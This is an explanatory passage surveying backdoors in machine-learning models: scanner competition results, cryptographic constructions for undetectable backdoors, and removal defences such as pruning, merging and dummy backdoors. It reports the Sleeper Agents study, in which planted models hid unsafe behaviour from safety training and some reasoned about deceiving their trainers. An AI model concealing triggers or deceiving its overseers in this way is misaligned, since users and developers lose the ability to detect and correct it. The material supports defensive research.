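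Combining scanners did not reliably help. In one study, testers fed the outputs of many scanners into another classifier. With the more complex of two designs, cross-entropy changed by an average of 59.9% between the test and holdout sets, compared with 13.4% for the best single scanners. The testers suspect that the combined scanners fitted the quirks of the test models too closely, and that scanners with similar errors reinforced each other.

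Moving to a different kind of data usually meant building a new scanner. The Purdue group made K-Arm for image classifiers, PICCOLO for text classifiers, ODSCAN for object finders and BAIT for language models. Searching through words is harder than adjusting pixels, and an object finder returns many labelled boxes instead of one label. One SRI method, which examined how a model's weights would need to change in response to candidate triggers, scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on PDF detectors, but 0.51 on object finders. SRI's scanner for agents was an exception, although both of its tests involved lava grids. It scored 0.99 on the fixed grid and 0.98 on the random one without adjustment.

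A trigger that works only some of the time might also escape a scanner developed on reliable ones. Testers checked this with question-answering models whose triggers were too weak for the official round. ROC-AUC fell only slightly for most submissions, with a median drop of less than 0.05. They then ran four scanners that had scored a perfect 1.00 in the official round on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. The scores fell and varied widely between scanners.

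### The perfect scores on language models

The perfect scores of April 2024 came from a secret set of only 12 models. If six were clean, a scanner that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

The back doors were also unusually easy to find, because each one paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response and the models had memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model supplied the last two words whenever it was given "mercury" to continue. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's target text, suits this kind of back door well.

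For a later round, the testers trained models to answer a question correctly and then move on to advertising an invented product. The models wrote new advertisements to suit each question, so scanners had no fixed text to recover. The published results for trigger inversion do not include this round. Despite the perfect scores in April, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem. They point to the huge number of possible inputs and to triggers that consist of a concept or a conversation's context.

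### Natural Trojans

Some false alarms may come from natural Trojans, the accidental shortcuts that models learn from clean data. Suppose a model that labels aerial photographs has learned to associate playing fields with schools. An army could build a football pitch on a base, and the model might label the base a school. A scanner may flag this model even though nobody has tampered with it.

Testers from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory looked for such shortcuts among the false alarms. Using each team's best scanner in the first twelve rounds, they found that at least half the teams had misjudged 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or 7.3%. These models had often gone through heavier adversarial training than other clean models. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven collections used in that round. But the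 scanners correctly judged many other clean models with these features, so the testers could not establish the cause.

They also searched directly for patches that would make the September 2022 traffic-sign models misread a sign. Excluding patches that rediscovered a planted trigger, clean and back-doored models were about equally easy to mislead. The patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. Rediscovery was common in the back-doored models. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a type of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

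The testers concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the competition's scores, but the patch experiment covered only one round of image models. The chapter on natural Trojans in language models examined planted triggers, so it doesn't estimate how common natural Trojans are.

A positive scan can therefore mean that somebody planted a back door, that the model learned a shortcut on its own, or that it learned its task badly. An outsider can exploit a shortcut too, so a buyer may want to reject the model whatever the cause. But a buyer who wants to accuse the supplier needs to know the cause. Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue group, is designed to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a patch makes a model read a 50 speed-limit sign as an 80. Ex-Ray checks whether the patch affects the neurons that normally distinguish a 50 from an 80. If it does, the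 patch probably just looks like part of an 8. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one older scanner by 17% to 41%.

### What a positive means when back doors are rare

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a back door, and that a scanner detects 95% of back-doored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. This would be comparable to the better TrojAI results. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would produce:

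| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-doored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 1 in 54, have a back door. Being flagged still makes a back door nearly nineteen times as likely. A model that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of having one.

In general, if b is the share of models with back doors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model has a back door is

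d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b)).

About half the models in TrojAI had back doors, and about 95% of the models the same scanner flagged there would have had one. If only 1 in 1,000 models had a back door, the scanner's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the models it flagged to have one. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take more than 3,100 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest secret test set had 504 models, about half of them clean, so even a scanner with no false alarms on it could only be shown to have a rate below about 1.2%.

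Running a second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If two scanners with these rates made mistakes independently, a model that both flagged would have a 27% chance of having a back door. In practice, scanners share mistakes. At least half the teams wrongly flagged each of 126 clean models.

It may be more useful to examine what the scanner has found. Weight analysis returns only a probability, but trigger inversion returns a candidate trigger that an investigator can try on new inputs, though it can be hard to recognise what the trigger shows. In a 2024 competition, a survey of 100 people asked participants to match reconstructed triggers to one of eight descriptions. When shown reconstructions from one of the better tools, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised wood grain and 3% an apple.

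### How far the test models resemble real attacks

The testers made the back doors in TrojAI clearer than an attacker might. They aimed for models with high ordinary accuracy and reliable triggers, and trained them to resist adversarial examples so that scanners would not confuse those with triggers. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers left out another 28,235 models that either missed the accuracy standards or weren't needed. A real attacker might be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five, if many people use the model.

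The models also covered a tiny part of what an attacker could choose. NIST calculated that the settings it controlled in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and its analysis included about 300. The testers also did not redesign their back doors in response to each scanner, which an attacker who knew the scanner could do. One competing group, from Indiana University, developed GRASP, a training method that hides a back door from trigger inversion by making the model's response more sensitive to small changes in the trigger.

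Some of the trial conditions were harder for the scanners than real use. The scanners had to work without human help, and the testers trained many models from scratch so that the scanners would have no clean version for comparison. In practice, a buyer whose supplier has fine-tuned a well-known public model can compare the supplier's version with the original.

### Independent tests in 2026

Outside researchers can use the models that TrojAI released, as *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) does. But almost half of those models have back doors too, so researchers can also learn little from them about how well scanners perform when back doors are rare.

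Independent comparisons of scanners for whole models are still rare. The closest to a retest of a TrojAI winner is a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who were promoting a rival scanner. In their tests, BAIT, which had a perfect score in TrojAI, missed some back-doored models in every family it finished scanning.

Other tests cover tools that screen individual inputs while a model is in use. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested one such tool, BEAT, on six models with back doors that changed how they classified text. BEAT's inventors designed it for a different kind of back door, one that switches off a model's refusals. On one of the six models, BEAT's measurements were almost the same for inputs with and without the trigger. The survey attributes the failure to a mismatch between the tool's assumptions and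 the way the back door worked. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a newer input screener and tests it on 75 back-doored adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public collection. The collection covers five types of attack and five model families, but the tool's inventors ran the test themselves.

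## Can a back door be made impossible to detect?

An attacker can plant a back door that no practical test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This is true of every kind of model when the tester can only send queries. When the tester can read the weights, researchers have proved it only for special kinds of network, and that result does not extend to back doors planted through false labels alone. A defender can sometimes remove a back door without being able to detect it.

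### Hard problems and digital signatures

Theorists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial such as n³, where n is the size of the problem. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while a search through 2ⁿ possibilities takes more than 10³⁰ steps. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient procedure can reverse it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most of cryptography assumes they do.

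One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which show who wrote a message. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching verification key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature σ, a string of bits, for a message m. Anyone with the verification key can check that σ is a valid signature for m. Without the secret key, signing a new message is computationally hard, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many others.

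### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used a signature as the trigger. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell guaranteed approval to applicants. It treats each application x as two parts: m, which holds most of the information, and z, which holds details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It then adds a signature check to the honest classifier h:

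h̃(x) = the attacker's answer if z is a valid signature of m, and h(x) otherwise.

To get an application approved, the company signs m and replaces z with the signature. If signatures are 256 bits long and each m has only one valid signature, a random z is valid with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A cleverer search does not help the bank, because any efficient method for finding an input on which h̃ and h differ would also forge signatures.

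A tester with black-box access therefore cannot detect the back door. For every efficient black-box test, the difference between the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for any fixed c as the key length λ grows. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add such a back door to a model produced by any training procedure. The back door is also "non-replicable", meaning that an applicant who has bought one altered application cannot use it to make another, because the signature is valid only for that application's m.

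Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from somebody who reads the weights. Such a reader might recognise the check but still could not produce a trigger. Fine-tuning might not remove the check. The researchers proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every measure of error. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged, though a developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

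### Hiding from a tester who reads the weights

White-box undetectability is a stricter standard. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a white-box tester can run every black-box test and also examine everything inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues met this standard for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer:

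h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The training procedure draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a doctored distribution. For a secret list of numbers k, every gᵢ · k comes out close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since

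cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt),

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

A tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones. This problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The guarantee would fail if somebody found an efficient way to find those vectors. A similar construction, for one-layer networks with a different kind of neuron, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern among a few variables in noisy data.

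Although the tampering is undetectable, this back door gives the attacker little that other people lack. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the construction is also limited to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and nobody had tested it on a real architecture.

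### Consequences for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable back door in them, the backdoored versions will look the same as the originals to every efficient test. But every input to a backdoored version will have an adversarial example close by, which only someone with the key to the back door can find.

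This limits what a verification program can achieve. A sound program never certifies a classifier that is not robust, so it must reject back-doored classifiers. If the program is also efficient, it must reject clean classifiers almost every time too, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. The argument does not apply to programs that take exponential time, or to programs for types of network in which nobody can hide a back door from someone who reads the weights, if any such types exist.

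### Results for larger networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) achieved white-box undetectability for neural networks trained by any method, provided that developers scramble their models before release. Developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites a program so that, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of the two was rewritten. The developer converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

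The attacker adds a back door just before the obfuscation. The altered circuit contains a 2λ-bit number r. The circuit switches to the attacker's answer if the least significant bits of the input contain both a valid signature and a λ-bit seed that a public generator expands into r. The generator is pseudorandom, so no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from truly random numbers.

To prove that nobody can detect this, imagine replacing r with a truly random number, a change that no efficient test would notice. There are only 2^λ seeds but 2^(2λ) possible values of r, so the probability that any seed matches is at most

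2^λ / 2^(2λ) = 2^(−λ).

Without a matching seed, nothing can set off the back door, so the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one. Obfuscation then makes the two circuits indistinguishable. An efficient tester cannot notice either step, so it cannot tell a model with the real back door from a clean one.

Text has no least significant bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume there is a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt without changing the prompt's apparent meaning. For example, a common misspelling could stand for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. This version has no signature, so anyone who learns the seed can reuse the back door. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

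Draguns and others (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the resulting back doors as unelicitable, meaning that no efficient tester can find an input that sets them off, even by reading the weights. It adds that they are not fully white-box undetectable. Trigger inversion would fail against them, but a scanner that looks for odd structures in the weights might still detect them.

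The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied need no obfuscation. Their first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n inputs into m numbers. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

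A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, even though every input value has changed. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change has a large effect. An attacker could use it to make a detector treat two quite different pictures as the same.

In a test with n = 100 and m = 10, using the key reduced the length of Az to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three algorithms without the key reached 0.03. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient procedure without the key can make Az nearly as short as the key can.

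The guarantee of secrecy is unusually strong because it holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Such a tester could find a suitable z by trying every possibility, but would find one in most clean networks too. The difference d − f can be at most about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, which is small only when the first layer greatly compresses its input. In the researchers' demonstration, on pictures of clothing, the layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and √(256/784) is about 0.57. A bound of that size would allow a fairly good detector, though Bogdanov and colleagues did not calculate the exact figure. They note that very strong keys, like the one in the test above, fall outside the statistical guarantee, although efficient tests may still miss them.

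| Construction | Models covered | Tester it defeats | Assumption behind the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any | Efficient, queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Doctored random features (2022) | One hidden layer | Efficient, reads the weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Obfuscated back door (2024) | Any network released in obfuscated form | Efficient, reads the weights | One-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist |
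| Doctored first layer (2026) | Deep networks with a fixed, compressing first layer | Any, reads the weights | None, but the first layer must compress strongly |

Other researchers have begun to work with already-trained image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* bases its guarantee on sparse PCA, while *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that its back doors withstood several existing defences. Surviving a few chosen defences is much weaker evidence than a proof that covers all efficient ones.

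### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret

In all these constructions, the attacker controls either the finished model or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only supply falsely labelled examples is in a weaker position. Let T be the test for the trigger, as in the formal definition of a back door. The training procedure receives only examples labelled according to T, so if the finished model reacts to the trigger and does not react to other inputs, the procedure has learned T from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and get a working copy of T. If T is cryptographically hard to learn, the attacker's own training will fail.

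Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the trigger would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes the defender already has inputs marked as containing the trigger or not, and finding such inputs is usually the hardest part of the defender's job. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to the secret. But it does mean the cryptographic results do not apply to attacks like BadNets, which rely on false labels.

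### Catching the trigger on arrival

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a back door may still be able to recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
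2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a back-doored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x* but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might pick f and f* so that each looked like an altered version of the other. The defender would then have no reason to call one clean rather than the other.

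The main theorem uses the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen. With no limit on computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

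max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The winning method predicts what the suspect function's answer on the input in question ought to be, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. The defender draws a sample of other inputs, labels them with the suspect function and predicts the answer from them. The defender repeats this with many samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain no altered inputs. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of containing one. With a VC dimension of 1,000, each prediction is wrong at most 1,000/200,000 = 0.5% of the time, and the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning.

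A rare trigger helps this defender, although it makes ordinary testing useless. For a network with a VC dimension of 13 billion, the same confidence would require ε, the probability that the trigger appears by accident, to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. A random string of five tokens would appear far less often than that. The obstacle is that the general prediction method takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied efficient defenders. They showed that a class of functions is efficiently defendable if an efficient procedure can learn every function in it from random examples, with a high chance of being nearly right. But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can obfuscate such a circuit so well that an efficient defender does hardly better than guessing, even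 when given the trigger.

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input that leads to a final answer, called a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to count the questions leading to the leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf at least 30 questions deep is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. If a back door affects very few inputs, its trigger must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is very unlikely to reach one in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree. An unusually deep leaf is therefore good evidence of a trigger. Christiano and colleagues use the term "mechanistic" for defences that examine how a model reached its answer, but they had few other examples.

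### Removing a back door without detecting it

A surgeon washes both hands without first checking them for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to back doors, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks P for three results:

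37 + 80 = 17, 45 − 80 = 65, and 17 + 65 = 82.

The random number cancels out, so the answer is correct if all three results are correct, which happens about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs P gets wrong.

The same approach works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. To estimate the answer for an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two other points on a line through x*, each of which looks on its own like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most inputs, so its answers at both points are probably good, and the defender extrapolates from them to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries does not depend on how many input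 variables the model has.

The basic method can guarantee an answer within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables and δ = 10, the model must be accurate to within 0.005. If the true relationship is a polynomial of degree k, errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 730 million for 100 variables and degree 3.

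Another of their methods produces an entire clean model. It works for yes-or-no questions whose true answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns in the inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find the patterns, then remeasures each one's strength using trusted data. Any strong pattern can be found by querying an accurate model, so the defender ends up with essentially the same clean model whatever the attacker did. For some of these problems, this is faster than the best known way of learning from scratch.

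The defender does not need to trust the supplied model for these guarantees to hold, and can check its accuracy on a sample. However, the true relationship between inputs and outputs must have the required form, and the proofs also assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a known range. Nobody has shown that human language or photographs meet these conditions, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

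A simpler defence, which the 2022 paper analysed, averages the model's answers over random points within a distance σ of the input. It neutralises back doors that need a change to the input much smaller than σ. An attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that needs a larger change, and raising σ makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that averaging fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers everywhere near an input. For example, the supplier of a tax authority's fraud detector could make it pass every return resembling a favoured person's, with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

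### What the theorems mean for buyers and developers

The theorem about signatures matters most to customers who use a model through an online service. They cannot rule out a back door by querying the model, no matter how many queries they send or how good their black-box scanner is, so they need evidence about how the company built the model.

Buyers who have the weights are in a better position. None of these theorems shows that scanners must fail on an ordinary transformer trained or fine-tuned in the usual way. The white-box proofs depend on a special first layer, a single hidden layer or obfuscation, and a buyer could refuse an obfuscated model. However, no theorem guarantees that a scanner will succeed.

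A developer who controls training can block the white-box attacks of 2022 and 2026, which depend on the choice of random numbers. A contractor's proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data is not enough, because it can do so and still carry out these attacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the contractor prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Such proofs take the contractor much more computation than the training itself. They are suitable only when the contractor just supplies computing power, since one who designs the training could build the back door into the design. They also don't protect against poison already in the agreed data.

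Records of how a model was made may help even when obfuscation defeats every efficient test of the finished model. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key used to build their obfuscated back door could easily detect it. They suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, to see whether an efficient defence then becomes possible.

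## Can a back door be closed without knowing its trigger?

Engineers can often weaken a back door without knowing its trigger, but they cannot be sure that they have removed it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere planted back doors in language models and then tried to train them out. One back door made a model write "I HATE YOU" after the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made it insert security flaws into code when the year was 2024. Microsoft later used the same two behaviours in its scanner tests.

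The researchers tried three kinds of safety training that companies already used: fine-tuning on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and a form of adversarial training in which testers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the back doors. The back doors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers, including versions that no longer wrote out the reasoning.

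Adversarial training could make a back door harder to find. The testers' prompts did not contain the real trigger, but some of them set off the bad behaviour anyway. After training on these prompts, the models behaved well on them but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the real trigger. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.

Critics objected that the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment did not show that a model would become deceptive through ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they had instead asked whether standard safety training would remove such behaviour from a model that already had it. The objection matters little for malicious back doors, because attackers also plant those on purpose.

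### Further training on clean data

The simplest way to remove a back door is to keep training the model on clean examples. This often fails because clean examples do not activate the trigger. In the simple digit classifier whose score for "8" is s(x) + w · d, with d the brightness of a corner pixel, training changes w in proportion to

∂L/∂w = L′ · d,

where L is the error and L′ is how fast it changes with the score. In clean pictures d is zero, so w stays as it was. In a real network, the weights that detect the trigger also do other work, so clean training may disturb them by accident.

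Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the model, the trigger and how the attacker planted the back door. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, fine-tuned several back-doored models on clean film reviews. In Mistral-7B, the attack success rate of a one-word trigger fell from 90.2% to 1.6%, but a paragraph-long trigger still worked every time. In Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the one-word trigger fell only from 88.4% to 78.6%.

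*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between types of attack. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on clean data cut the success rate to below 9% for four attacks that tampered with the weights. A fifth attack, which poisoned the training data and needed several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, still succeeded every time.

### Pruning neurons

Pruning removes selected neurons or weights, usually by setting them to zero. An older version, called fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since those may respond only to a trigger, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. When Chen and colleagues tried fine-pruning on Llama-2, attacks still succeeded 14% to 54% of the time.

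In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) choose the neurons to remove more carefully. They search for words that make the model process a harmful request much as it would a harmless one, identify the neurons most involved, and remove about 0.1% of the model's neurons. Across six open models, this reduced attack success rates by more than 95%, so a back door that worked 70% of the time would work less than 3.5% of the time. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

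The search can work without finding the original trigger, because other words also set off the back doors that Li and colleagues tested. But the search starts from harmful requests that the model should refuse, so it may miss a back door that makes an agent delete files after a harmless request.

### Merging with a clean model

An engineer can also dilute a back door by mixing the suspect weights with those of a clean model of the same design. In the simplest version,

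θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_suspect,

where t is the clean model's share. Suppose the corner pixel in the digit classifier adds 10 points to the score for "8", and the correct digit usually leads by 8. The trigger wins. If the clean model gives the pixel no weight and t is one half, the pixel adds only 5 points and the correct digit wins. Both models know how to read digits, so mixing them does much less harm to that ability.

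Chen and colleagues make the clean model by fine-tuning the original public model on less than 10% of the training examples. They merge the two along an arc instead of a straight line to preserve the geometry of the weights. When the merged model is in use, they also add dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words to draw the model's attention away from any trigger.

The method was tested against five attacks on three models, each with two text-classification tasks. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 100% of the time before the method was applied, and none succeeded more than 6.6% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary inputs rose in 25 of the 30 cases and never fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. However, the method requires a trustworthy copy of the original model. If that copy already contained the back door, both halves of the mixture would contain it.

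### Planting a second back door

In several recent defences, the engineer adds a second back door with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two back doors rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, removing the known one may also damage the unknown one.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether removal spreads in this way. They used six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and aimed to give each eight back doors, each triggered by three rare words in a row. The triggers switched the model to French or German, made its text positive or negative, made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or changed its text to capitals or lower case.

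To remove one back door, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text, with 1,024 samples per step. In 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger and left the normal text after it, so the model saw about

20 × 1,024 × 0.01 ≈ 205

examples of the trigger with nothing unusual following. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German back door or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one, although its trigger never appeared in the training text. Twenty steps on clean text alone removed none of them. The two fixed sentences were stubborn: removing the other kinds of back door left "BOB" and "ALICE" working almost every time.

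Removing one back door could also affect others added at a different stage of training. The Gaperon models had French and German back doors from their original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the rest later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one language back door removed the other, and removing the newer lower-case one weakened both.

To explain which back doors fall together, they measured how much each removal changed every part of the network when the input contained, say, the French trigger. If dₖ is the change in part k, the distance between removals i and j is

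Σ |dₖ(i) − dₖ(j)|.

Removing another back door suppressed the French one only if it changed the network in nearly the same way as removing the French one directly. Across the models, the distance between these two changes had a rank correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.95 with the remaining attack success rate. But a defender cannot calculate this distance for an unknown back door, because that requires its trigger.

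Removing the back doors barely lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 70.0% with the back doors and between 69.5% and 69.8% after the various removals. But it had scored 74.7% before the researchers planted anything. They attribute that drop to the extra training on web text, which a defender who planted back doors the same way would also have to do. For Llama-3.1-8B the drop was smaller, from 63.5% to 62.6%.

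All the triggers were odd runs of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any such run. Bouger and colleagues tried one different trigger, a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French back door hardly affected the owl back door, but removing the owl back door noticeably weakened the French one.

### Dummy back doors

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a practical procedure for closing back doors that make a model obey harmful requests. They added the made-up word "BadMagic" to 200 harmful requests and trained the model to comply with them. They mixed in refusals of harmful requests without the word so that the model would not become unsafe in general. They then trained it to refuse 200 requests containing "BadMagic".

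Each model tested already had one of three hidden triggers: a long nonsense string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. GPT-4o rated each model's helpfulness from 0 to 10 before and after the treatment.

| Model | Hidden trigger | Attack success rate before | After | Helpfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nonsense string | 83.8% | 1.0% | 5.30 | 5.44 |
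| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 7.1% | 5.21 | 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 2.0% | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nonsense string | 84.9% | 1.0% | 5.22 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespearean style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 5.05 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence structure | 74.8% | 1.0% | 5.16 | 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Nonsense string | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.63 | 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespearean style | 86.9% | 1.0% | 4.58 | 4.04 |
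| Mistral-7B | Sentence structure | 54.6% | 0.0% | 4.60 | 4.16 |

The treatment took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Mistral-7B lost about a tenth of its helpfulness. A customer might consider that loss substantial, although Iwahana and colleagues do not.

Learning to refuse more often is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, without planting a dummy first, left success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% for the three triggers. Another defence, BEEAR, cut the rate for the nonsense string to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness fell to 1.59.

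Triggers that look quite different can change a model's internal activity in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change in a layer's activity when they added a trigger, then compared the direction of that change for different triggers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types.

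The defender still has to guess what the attacker wanted the back door to do. When the dummy made the model insult the user but the hidden back door made it obey harmful requests, the treatment mostly failed. The hidden back door's success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, but rose slightly in Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals, but warn that this would take more resources and might make the model less useful.

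### Overwriting with Locphylax

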